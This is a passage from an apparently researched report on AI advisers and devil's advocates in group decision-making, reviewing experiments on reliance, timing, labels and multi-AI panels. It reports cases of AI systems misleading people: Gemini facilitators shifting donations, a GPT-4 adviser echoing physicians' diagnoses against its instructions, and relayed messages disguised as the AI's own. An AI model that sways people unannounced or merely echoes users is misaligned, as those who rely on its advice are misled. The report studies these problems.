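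The physicians in Chanda's study accepted CORA's correct contradictions only about 1.8 times as often as its incorrect ones. They improved because CORA contradicted 171 of their wrong answers and only 48 of their right ones. An expert committee makes fewer mistakes, so the same adviser would have less to correct and would wrongly contradict the committee more often.

### How much the rates vary

Some experts are much harder to mislead. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians made 1,680 diagnoses before and after seeing a model's help. They corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and changed no correct ones to wrong ones. The result is impressive, but it is weak evidence that physicians resist bad advice unless the model was often wrong where they had been right.

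Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AI teammates. Wrong suggestions misled the teams in 1.7% of the relevant cases, and the teams passed up correct suggestions in 3.9%. But when one of the AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the share of correct suggestions the team passed up rose to 64.5%. An adviser that endorses a committee's mistake can thus make the committee much less likely to accept a later objection. When a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for telling which was right.

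The trivia teams also reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first. Asch's experiments gave some reason to expect this, since even a wrong dissenter made people more likely to think for themselves. In Chanda's data, by contrast, the physician and CORA both started out wrong in 44 decisions, and none of those decisions ended up correct. The trivia players could talk to each other and the physicians could not, which may explain the difference.

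Results from working clinics are also mixed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The system made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other encounters, a risk in the clinician's first notes was absent from the final version. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, so the advice usually neither harmed nor improved them.

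AI advice can also lead people to decide when they should have waited, which neither reliance rate measures. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that the AI answered wrongly. With the AI available, participants almost stopped answering "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalizing errors only reduced the effect. For a committee, "I don't know" usually means ordering another test or postponing the vote, and a fluent adviser could discourage both.

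### Groups can lean on AI more than individuals do

A group might catch an AI's mistakes more often than a person working alone, since any member can notice one. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* with 326 American online workers. Some worked alone, and others worked in groups of two or three that had to agree in a text chat. They read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. All of them saw the predictions of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts have used. Those predictions were right for only 57% of the defendants in the experiment.

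| | Individuals (93) | Groups (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct final predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups agreed with the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Judging by the chat logs, this may have been partly because some members used the AI as a tiebreaker when they could not convince each other. One wrote "let's just go with the machine". The AI was poorly suited to this role because it was right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. Using an AI as a tiebreaker could also make it less likely to protect a minority view, because it ends the disagreement that the adviser is supposed to keep alive.

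The one advantage groups had over individuals was that they were more confident when they correctly rejected the AI's prediction. Groups whose members judged the defendants in different ways relied on the AI less but were no more accurate.

These figures measure agreement with the AI rather than its influence. Participants saw the AI's prediction before giving their own, so some of the 68% would have made the same mistake without seeing it. The participants were also paid volunteers making a prediction that is hard for anyone, and a board of specialists may have better grounds for overruling an AI.

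A smaller study, *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 46 master's students worked on 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that answered 13 of them correctly. The chatbot misled students in groups less often than students working alone. Groups finished with 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, compared with 69% for individuals. There were only six groups, so this is weak evidence. Still, the difference from Chiang's result makes sense. The students had to write down their own answers before they saw the chatbot's. A student who had solved a puzzle could also show the others why the AI was wrong, but nobody in Chiang's chat rooms could prove that a defendant would stay out of trouble. Many committee decisions are more like the defendant cases, because no member can prove which answer is right.

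### When AI agents shift the consensus

An AI can also move a group without recommending anything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents running on Qwen2.5-VL into groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape in writing, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody knew whether their partner was human. The researchers varied the number of agents and measured how alike the group's descriptions were at the end.

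With 3 agents in the group, the descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group, but they were 23% less alike with 8 agents and 14.5% less alike with 12. With 18 agents the group converged again, but mostly on the agents' way of describing things. Groups led by humans settled on comparisons to real things, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares. The six people grouped with the 18 agents also reported less agreement with the final description than people in groups with few agents.

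The agents had this influence because their descriptions were similar from the start and changed less from round to round. In groups with 8 agents, the researchers told some agents to hold more firmly to their own wording. Agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. A stubborn adviser might likewise leave a committee more divided and still shape what it discusses.

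The shape game had no right answer and nothing at stake, so these percentages do not transfer to a committee. The finding is most relevant to panels of several AIs built on the same model, because a single adviser has no fellow agents to back it up. It still suggests that a committee should record its members' positions before the AI contributes, so that it can tell whether they reached a consensus themselves or drifted into it under the AI's influence.

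### A baseline check on past cases

A committee can estimate its adoption and resistance rates before it adds a dissenter. It needs perhaps 40 past cases whose right answer is now reasonably clear and whose details the members have forgotten. Someone outside the committee removes any information that emerged later. That person then has the AI write two short messages for each case, one arguing for the right answer and one for a plausible wrong answer. Members should know that some messages will be wrong.

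For each case, members write down their own answers, then discuss the case and agree on a decision. They then read one of the messages and decide again. The organizer shows a contradicting message in about half of the cases and an agreeing one in most of the others, so that members do not learn to expect an objection every time. In a few cases, the organizer shows no message and only asks the committee to reconsider, to measure how often it changes its decision without one. Qazi's and Chanda's experiments tested recommendations, so some contradicting messages should recommend another plan and others should only object to the committee's plan.

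Suppose the committee accepts 5 of 8 right objections and 4 of 12 wrong ones. Its adoption rate is about 63% and its resistance rate 67%. The invented adviser makes 6 right and 9 wrong objections per 100 decisions, so the committee would fix about 3.8 errors and lose 3 good decisions, a small gain. But 4 out of 12 is a very rough estimate of the share of wrong objections this committee accepts. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%, so the net effect could range from a gain of nearly 3 good decisions per 100 to a loss of about 2.

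A check of this size can therefore detect only large problems. If the committee accepted 10 of the 12 wrong objections, the plausible range for its true acceptance rate would start at about 52%, and the same adviser would do harm even if the rate were that low. Such a committee should first learn to check the adviser's claims against the case file, then repeat the exercise with new cases.

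## What happened when AI dissenters joined human groups

Since 2024, researchers have put language models into live group discussions to object, or to slow down a group that was agreeing too fast. Five such experiments cover 856 groups, all made up of strangers typing in a chat window. Their results conflict, partly because the researchers defined success differently.

### Objecting to the majority or to another AI

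The first test came from the researchers who had found that groups followed a wrong risk prediction more often than individuals did. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 350 online volunteers in 120 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, members first wrote down their own predictions. They then saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted, and the majority decided. The researchers had deliberately made RiskComp flawed by removing Black defendants with few earlier offenses from its training data. In the experiment, it predicted correctly for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

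In 96 of the groups, a devil's advocate running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 joined the chat and argued against either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's prediction. Some groups got a static advocate, which posted three short critiques at the start and nothing after that. Others got an interactive one, which classified each message as analysis of the case, a question or neither. If the message was analysis, the advocate checked whether the writer agreed with the position it was supposed to attack. It replied only if the writer agreed, with a sentence or two challenging the writer's reasoning.

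Of the four versions, only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp's predictions made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no decision is roughly 7 percentage points at most, or about half a case out of every eight. The evidence is also weak, because the researchers made 12 comparisons, testing four advocates against the control groups on three measures. If no advocate had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46%.

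If the gain is real, it probably came from the extra discussion, since groups with an advocate wrote about 200 words more than groups without one. It did not come from groups obeying the advocate, which argued against RiskComp in every case. RiskComp was right in about 56% of cases, so a group that always followed the advocate would have been wrong more often than right. Asch's dissenter also helped despite giving wrong answers. But most of the gain came on defendants like those in RiskComp's training data. The advocate made no reliable difference on the defendants RiskComp usually got wrong, where groups most needed to distrust its predictions.

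Advocates that challenged the majority had no significant effect on accuracy, whether they were static or interactive. This is the more relevant result for a committee that wants an adviser to question its plan. Only 40 groups had such an advocate, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Chiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's arguments were too weak to change anyone's mind, or that attacking members' opinions made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp.

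The volunteers who worked with the one successful advocate did not think it had helped. They rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest of any group, against 4.42 for volunteers whose advocate posted its critiques of RiskComp only at the start. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less useful than the control groups did (3.82 against 4.41).

In the chat logs, GPT-3.5 repeated itself, asked about facts not in the file and sometimes replied after the conversation had moved on, which may be why some people lost patience with the advocates. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." GPT-3.5 could also be useful, as when it reminded a group that the defendant was 21 and not a juvenile.

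### Speaking up for a junior

Everyone in those groups had the same standing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which one member had a reason to keep quiet, in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 Koreans, with an average age of 27, into 24 groups of four, and randomly made three people in each group seniors and one a junior. The seniors were supposed to decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus, but everyone received the same pay.

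Each group chose an employee to promote to team leader and a contractor to hire. The seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability, and the junior had instructions to make an impression with a bold choice. As intended, seniors tended to prefer the safe option and juniors the risky one.

The groups held one discussion without AI and one with an adviser running on GPT-4o, which posted every eight turns. One part of the system summarized the position that at least two of the four members shared. Another wrote a reply that began by agreeing and then asked a question to make the group reconsider, and a third checked that the reply did not repeat an earlier one. In 12 of the 24 groups, the junior member could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion (relayed dissent). The senior members did not know about the private channel, and the AI kept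 posting counterarguments it had generated itself so that they would not guess.

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Relayed dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfied with the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Had influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

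The first row shows the study's measure of psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without suffering for it. The relay was meant to protect that feeling but lowered it by more than a point. Juniors who had the relay typed more, about 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In interviews, seniors admitted to disregarding the adviser. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors lost out only when the AI was conveying their own view, because they had to watch it fail and could not step in to claim it. Juniors also found it hard to follow the discussion, write private messages and wait for the AI's next turn.

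Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, which made it less credible, as it would a human member. This was likely to happen because the system was designed to question whatever the group currently favored.

The plain counterarguments left juniors more satisfied but no more comfortable speaking. One junior reported no longer feeling like "the only one who stood out from the group", which is similar to how Asch's subjects felt about their partner. But Lee and colleagues describe the groups' decisions as largely unchanged by the AI, and across the whole experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether listening to the juniors would have improved the decisions. The ratings for each version of the AI also come from only 12 juniors, who answered a single question about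 each feeling.

The experiment does not rule out every kind of relay. The newsletter that argued for reading out anonymous doubts assumed the group would know that someone in the room held them. These seniors thought they were reading a machine's opinion, so they had no reason to think a colleague held it.

### Waiting until a group agrees too quickly

An adviser that posts every eight turns will interrupt some groups that are still arguing and reach others after they have already agreed. Córdova and colleagues instead let a model decide when to speak in their hiring task. They divided 138 groups equally among three conditions: no AI, a facilitator whose messages everyone could read, and a private assistant for each member. In each AI condition, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) voted unanimously for the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without AI.

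The software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored three actions from 0 to 100 on how much each would help at that moment. The actions were summarizing the discussion, nudging a quiet member to contribute and playing devil's advocate. The instructions defined 80 to 100 as a strong need, 60 to 70 as moderate, 40 to 50 as neutral and 10 to 30 as counterproductive. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind in fewer than 75 words. If someone posted while it was writing, the software discarded the message and scored the conversation again, so the AI was less likely to reply to a point the group had moved on from.

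The score for playing devil's advocate rose when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives and nobody objected. It fell when they already disagreed, when they had not yet proposed anything concrete, or when the AI had recently objected. In its message, the AI named the group's favorite and argued for a rival. For example, if three members had all written "B looks best" after two minutes, and one of them had earlier mentioned candidate A's excellent teaching, the score might be 85, and the AI would ask whether A's teaching deserved more weight. The AI could not know whether A was better, because it could not see the candidates' ratings.

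The researchers chose the threshold of 70 using their scoring guide and pilot conversations. They did not compare it with other thresholds, so the experiment cannot show whether 60 or 85 would have worked better.

The experiment also cannot show that the objections produced the gain, because the AI delivered them alongside summaries and nudges. Summaries reached nearly all participants in both AI conditions. Devil's advocate messages reached 76% of participants in groups with the shared facilitator and 56% of those with private assistants, while nudges reached 59% and 22%. Perhaps summaries alone would have done as well. The experiment could not test this because no groups received only summaries or only objections.

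### Would a majority vote show the same gain?

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if it voted unanimously for the best candidate. A group that split two to one in her favor therefore counted as a failure, although most committees would have hired her. An AI that persuaded the third member to join the other two would have raised the success rate without changing who got the job.

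The paper gives enough information to narrow down how many groups had a correct majority, though it does not report the number. It reports that the odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were 4.11 times as high with private assistants as without AI, and 4.75 times as high with the shared facilitator. Those figures and their margins of error match 23 unanimous groups without AI, 37 with private assistants and 38 with the shared facilitator.

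| Groups, out of 46 | No AI | Private assistants | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Right, as a share of unanimous groups | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups were right about equally often in all three conditions. The AI mainly made more groups unanimous, including a few more that were wrong.

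Under majority scoring, the result depends on how the split groups voted, and these groups were far more common without AI. If two members voted for the best candidate in half of the split groups, the success rate would be about 58% without AI and 65% or 66% with it. The gain would shrink from 24 points to about 8, too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from chance. The gain would be about 13 points if a third of the split groups had such a majority, and it would disappear if around three-quarters did. Some of the gain may therefore remain under majority scoring, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

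More information does not fully explain the gain either. Groups with private assistants did about as well as those with the shared facilitator, although they brought out hardly more private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups did (1.9 against 1.7). In 12 groups with private assistants, every member ended up knowing enough to see that she was best, and 10 of those groups voted for her unanimously. The same was true of 15 unaided groups, of which 9 voted for her unanimously. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the assistants helped members act together on what they already knew. That is useful to a committee that must be unanimous, but it is different from dissent and could also help a committee unite behind a mistake.

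### More facts, no better choice

A larger experiment counted majorities and found no gain. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and no member knew all of them. With each positive fact counted as +1 and each negative fact as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But every member's own facts made Myloria look best.

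Some groups discussed the choice without help, some first read a message telling them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator. The facilitator was either a sixth volunteer or GPT-4o, and neither had any information about the cities beforehand. Both had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to track the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Unlike Córdova's facilitator, it did not play devil's advocate, so the experiment tests only the facilitation half of that role.

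Groups with GPT-4o brought out 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups, without sending more messages. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of unaided ones. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. A majority chose Eldoron in 31% of unaided groups, 30% of groups with a human facilitator, 23% of groups with GPT-4o and 21% of groups that had read the message. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

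Lack of information was only part of the problem. If each group had added up the positive and negative facts raised in its discussion, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups' choices tracked what they had heard about Myloria almost twice as strongly as what they had heard about Eldoron. Members arrived preferring Myloria and apparently continued to judge the evidence in its favor.

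In many of these groups, a dissenter could have pointed out that the facts already in the chat favored Eldoron. GPT-4o had instructions to keep score but not to press the point when the group ignored the score. Whether pressing it would have changed any votes is unknown, but the behavior of the seniors in Lee's experiment suggests that some groups would still have ignored it.

### A false sense of inclusion

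An adviser that does not improve decisions might still be worth having if it makes the process fairer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined this in two experiments with real money. Working in groups of three, 879 online volunteers helped decide how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it for five minutes and then divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more closely at the end had more influence on the final payout.

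The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all with the same simple instructions. The second used Gemini with 225 groups. Each group held one discussion without AI, one with a facilitator that mainly summarized, and one with a facilitator that checked for a set list of common problems and responded to them. It most often detected that members had agreed too early or without giving reasons. It detected this 636 times, or nearly three times per discussion, so in practice the facilitator often questioned an emerging agreement.

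Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but there was little room for an increase, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. More agreement would not have meant a better decision either, because nobody can say what the correct split between orphans and rainforests is.

The AI facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the problem-spotting facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarizing one. Nobody had told Gemini to prefer any charity. Judging from the chat logs, it seems to have shifted the results by repeating members' proposals, which gave an unusual split more weight than a single mention would have. Parisi and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, but the two shifts are too large to dismiss easily as chance (p < 0.001).

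Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, and around 200 of them said it had made the discussion more inclusive. One said it "made sure everyone was heard". The transcripts do not support this. Participants' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with AI as without it, and together they sent 14 messages per discussion with AI and 15 without. When asked straight after each round, they also didn't report feeling more heard with AI, giving an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without.

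Chiang and colleagues found the opposite error, in which people thought they were doing worse when they were probably doing slightly better. Members' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether an AI adviser improved their decision or gave everyone a fair hearing.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single difference can explain the results.

| Study | Groups | Model | When the AI spoke | Effect on decisions |
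|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 120 of two or three | GPT-3.5 | At the start, or when a member backed the view under attack | Small gain in accuracy for one of four versions |
| Lee and colleagues | 24 of four | GPT-4o | Every eight turns | Little change, no right answer |
| Córdova and colleagues | 138 of three | GPT-5 | When a score passed 70 | More unanimous correct votes |
| Alsobay and colleagues | 281 of five | GPT-4o | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | No significant change |
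| Parisi and colleagues | 293 of three | Mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash | In the problem-spotting version, when it detected a listed problem | Shifts of up to 5.5 points, no right answer |

The most plausible explanation for the gap between the two hidden-profile experiments is a difference in members' initial preferences. In Córdova's task, the facts each member held favored a different candidate, so one person in every group had reason to prefer the best one. The AI only had to keep the discussion open long enough for that person to be heard. In Alsobay's task, all five members had reason to prefer the same wrong city. Groups in the airline-pilot experiment also did far better when one member already preferred the best candidate.

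The outcome measure probably explains some of the remaining difference. About 90% of Alsobay's groups were already unanimous, and the researchers counted majorities anyway. An AI that mainly brought split groups together could have added almost nothing there, but it would have looked very effective in Córdova's experiment, where half of the unaided groups ended up split.

The other experiments give little evidence that devil's advocacy explains the difference between Córdova's results and Alsobay's, although only Córdova's facilitator used it. GPT-3.5 challenged the majority without improving accuracy, and the seniors still determined most decisions when GPT-4o offered counterarguments. However, both models were weaker than GPT-5, and Lee's advocate spoke on a fixed schedule, so GPT-5 may have written better objections and timed them better. None of the five experiments gave an older and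 a newer model the same role in the same task, so the effect of model quality is unknown.

Group size could also matter. Persuading one person in a group of three can create a majority or complete a unanimous vote, while a member who changes sides in a group of five may still be outnumbered. A facilitator also has more quiet people to draw out in a larger group, which may be why GPT-4o increased information sharing so clearly.

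### What nobody has tested

Chiang's devil's advocates argued against the majority's view or RiskComp's output, whatever it was. Lee's questioned whatever the group favored, and Córdova's facilitator responded to how quickly the group agreed. None of these advisers objected because it had concluded that the group was wrong, so we can learn almost nothing from these experiments about how a group would respond to an adviser that reads the whole case file and speaks only when it disagrees.

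The studies also provide little evidence about the harm a dissenter can do to a good decision. In the hidden-profile tasks, most members began with a preference for the wrong option, so almost any disruption could have helped. A competent committee more often begins with a sound plan, which a dissenter could persuade it to abandon.

The largest gap in the evidence is on expert committees with real stakes. The participants were volunteers who met once, had no special knowledge of the subject and would not have to live with the decision. Chiang's volunteers could earn an extra 40 cents for each correct prediction, and Córdova's could earn $1.50 for a correct choice. Parisi's volunteers decided where real donations went, but the money was not theirs.

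Specialists may dismiss an adviser even faster than Lee's seniors did, because they have better reasons to trust their own judgment. Or they may benefit more from a good objection, because they can check it against the file and what they know. Familiarity could also change the effect, since colleagues who meet every week would hear the adviser hundreds of times and learn whether its objections were usually right, which nobody can learn in a single session of an hour or two.

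The Mainz tumor board had specialists and real patients, but its AI models recommended treatments instead of arguing against the board's plan. There was also no similar board working without the models to compare it with.

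## Choosing the adviser's role, timing and voice

None of the five group experiments tested a design that a hospital or company could copy unchanged. A designer still has to decide what the adviser argues against, whose objection it presents, when it speaks, how many AI voices take part, what form an objection takes and who hears it. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of people deciding alone, so it shows more clearly what to avoid than what works best.

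### What the adviser argues against

An AI adviser usually challenges the majority's view. This makes sense when a committee decides unaided, because the majority's plan is then what is most likely to need correcting. But a system that always opposes the majority changes sides whenever the majority does, which made the adviser less credible to the seniors in Lee's study. Opposing the majority also didn't make any group in Chiang's experiment more accurate.

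The adviser can instead argue against another AI's recommendation, as the one successful advocate in Chiang's experiment did. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which "counter-explanations", or reasons an AI's prediction might be wrong, reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations in its favor. It proposes showing them when a user's trust is high. Attaching doubts to every prediction could make people reject the good ones too. Arguing against another AI suits a committee that already uses a risk score, but it doesn't address the mistakes members make without any AI. If both systems run on the same model, the adviser may also miss the errors that the other makes.

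A third target is a view that nobody in the room holds, such as option A in the hidden profile. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a narrow version, a speech agent that reads a shared document and follows the conversation. It speaks only when the group misses or misstates a fact, after giving people a chance to correct it themselves, and it shows a source for every claim on a screen. Its designers can check each interruption against the document to measure whether it was justified. Missing opinions are harder to handle than missing facts because there is no limit to them, and whoever writes the adviser's instructions decides which ones the committee hears. If members keep answering "we already covered that", the adviser is guessing what is missing instead of following the discussion.

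A first version of the adviser is safest if it only points out missing facts. It can start challenging the committee's plans once it has shown that it can find facts the committee has really missed.

### Whose objection it is

An objection can come from the AI's own disagreement, an instruction to argue the other side, or a human member whose view the AI relays. Members need to know which, because they can learn something different about the decision from each.

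| Source | Suggested label |
|---|---|
| The adviser's own disagreement | "The AI reviewed the file before seeing your votes and reached a different conclusion." |
| An assigned case | "We told the AI to argue against this plan. It has not concluded that the plan is wrong." |
| Relayed dissent | "A committee member raised this point. The AI reworded it, and the member approved the wording." |

The adviser's own disagreement is evidence that the plan may be wrong, but only if the model is good at judging plans of that kind. When the adviser is assigned a case to argue, the dissent doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so a committee can use it even in a field where the model is weak. However, the committee will hear that dissent whether or not anything is wrong. Dissent that the adviser relays from other people can contain knowledge that isn't in any file, such as a nurse's impression that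 a patient will not tolerate another operation.

In Lee's experiment, every message from the system was labelled "AI Agent", including those that relayed the juniors' views. Several participants told Lee and colleagues that they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. These comments support telling the committee when a message relays a person's view, even if the label doesn't name that person. But a builder should not pass off the AI's own arguments as a colleague's, because members who found out would doubt every relayed message afterwards.

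Relaying has drawbacks even when the label is accurate. One junior complained that the AI had conveyed an idea "too formally", and another asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Lee and colleagues recommend letting senders preview, edit and approve the text and choose when it appears. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) presents a similar system for people in the same room, in which a shared proxy speaks aloud the points members give it privately.

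The suggested label also protects a lone dissenter poorly, because in a group of three seniors and one junior, the seniors will know at once who wrote the message. Lee and colleagues think hiding the human source could still be worthwhile where open dissent is severely punished, but they advise against it as a default. Lee and Lee (2026) add in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that anonymity can keep a member safe but take away any credit for the idea.

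A relayed view can also be wrong. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, warn that amplifying minority opinions without checking them may introduce new biases. The adviser should compare any factual claim with the file and post what it finds next to the member's point. If members still ask whether the AI or one of them is speaking, the label isn't clear enough.

### Before or after the committee commits

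An adviser can widen the discussion by speaking before members have positions to defend, but waiting lets them form their own judgments without its influence.

The most direct comparison comes from doctors working alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians weighed possible diagnoses, chose a final one and proposed next steps. One group could use a customized GPT-4 from the start. The other first answered with conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave its answers to the AI, read the AI's analysis and kept or revised those answers.

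Physicians who used the AI second scored 75% before consulting it, which served as the baseline. They scored 6.8 points above the baseline after consulting it, and physicians who used the AI first scored 9.9 points above it. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but they may still differ, since the plausible range runs from 1.7 points in favor of using the AI second to 7.6 points in favor of using it first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

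Speaking first would probably work less well on an expert committee than it did here. GPT-4 scored 87% by itself, so a physician who copied it would usually have improved. Specialists who are better than their adviser have more to lose from adopting its view early. Advice that came second also did some harm, making the physicians' final diagnosis and next steps worse in 12 cases while improving them in 52.

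When the AI spoke second, it also tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses, which is a more serious problem for a dissenter. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time when it had received those answers, compared with 3% when it had seen only the case. An adviser that repeats the committee's views this way has little left to object to. The remedy is to have the model reach its conclusion in a separate session that contains only the case file, since telling it to ignore the members' views did not work.

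The only comparison in groups, by Natali and colleagues, involved just six student teams. Teams that discussed each puzzle before consulting the chatbot were misled by it less often but also ignored more of its correct answers. They got 75% of the puzzles right, while teams that saw the chatbot's answer first got 79%. However, the teams that discussed first had only one minute to consider the chatbot's answer, while the others had two minutes to discuss it. A committee that hears its adviser last therefore has to leave enough time to consider the adviser's objection.

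#### Sending a disagreement to someone else

People who have committed to an answer are slow to give it up. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that doesn't require them to. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The paper simulates this with more than 41,000 decisions from 10 existing datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

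People who received the AI's answer as advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was correct and contradicted their own, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received it as advice. The tiebreaker procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

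An adviser to an expert committee may not be right often enough to justify an outside tiebreaker. The hypothetical adviser described earlier raises 6 right objections and 9 wrong ones per 100 decisions, so without it the committee would be right in 9 of those 15 cases. At Berger and colleagues' rates, the committee would be right in about 9.2 of them if it heard the objections and decided for itself, and in about 8.5 if an outside tiebreaker decided. By the same arithmetic, the tiebreaker is the better choice only if at least 47% of the adviser's objections are right. Using a tiebreaker also takes time, since between 22% and 49% of cases in the datasets needed one.

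#### Waiting for fast agreement

The facilitator in Córdova's experiment objected when a group agreed quickly. This timing avoids interrupting groups that are still arguing, but quick agreement may only mean that a case is easy. Models are also poor at finding the right moment in a live conversation. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), people reviewing group chats endorsed the moments that models had chosen for a message 34.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for moments that participants had picked in hindsight. For half of the messages, the moments that different people considered ideal were more than two turns apart.

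Having the adviser speak at a fixed point avoids this problem. The best default is for members to vote privately, discuss the case and reach a provisional decision before the adviser speaks. The adviser then has a definite plan to object to, and the private votes show what members thought without its help. Unusually fast agreement can be a reason to spend longer on the objection. If members tend to reply that the matter is closed, the adviser is speaking too late. If their private votes start to match its conclusions, they are probably seeing its view too early.

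### One voice or several

A builder could run several AI advisers and show the committee how they split. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 online participants in Japan, who worked alone. Each made 50 predictions about one topic: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second one. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple prediction program that was right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

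Participants answered more accurately with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The AIs' level of agreement mattered more than their number. The table covers three-AI panels and cases where a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

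| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous panel | With one dissenting AI | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | With one dissenting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Participants relied too much on unanimous panels, and a single dissenting AI reduced this, much as the dissenter in Asch's experiments helped people trust their own eyes. But the dissenting AI also made participants less willing to follow the majority when it was right. When participants disagreed with the majority, their final answers were no more accurate with a split panel than with a unanimous one, and slightly less accurate on the income task. Tsuchiya and Baba also did not assign the splits at random. The cases on which the programs disagreed tended to differ from those on which they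 agreed, so the cases themselves may explain part of the difference between split and unanimous panels.

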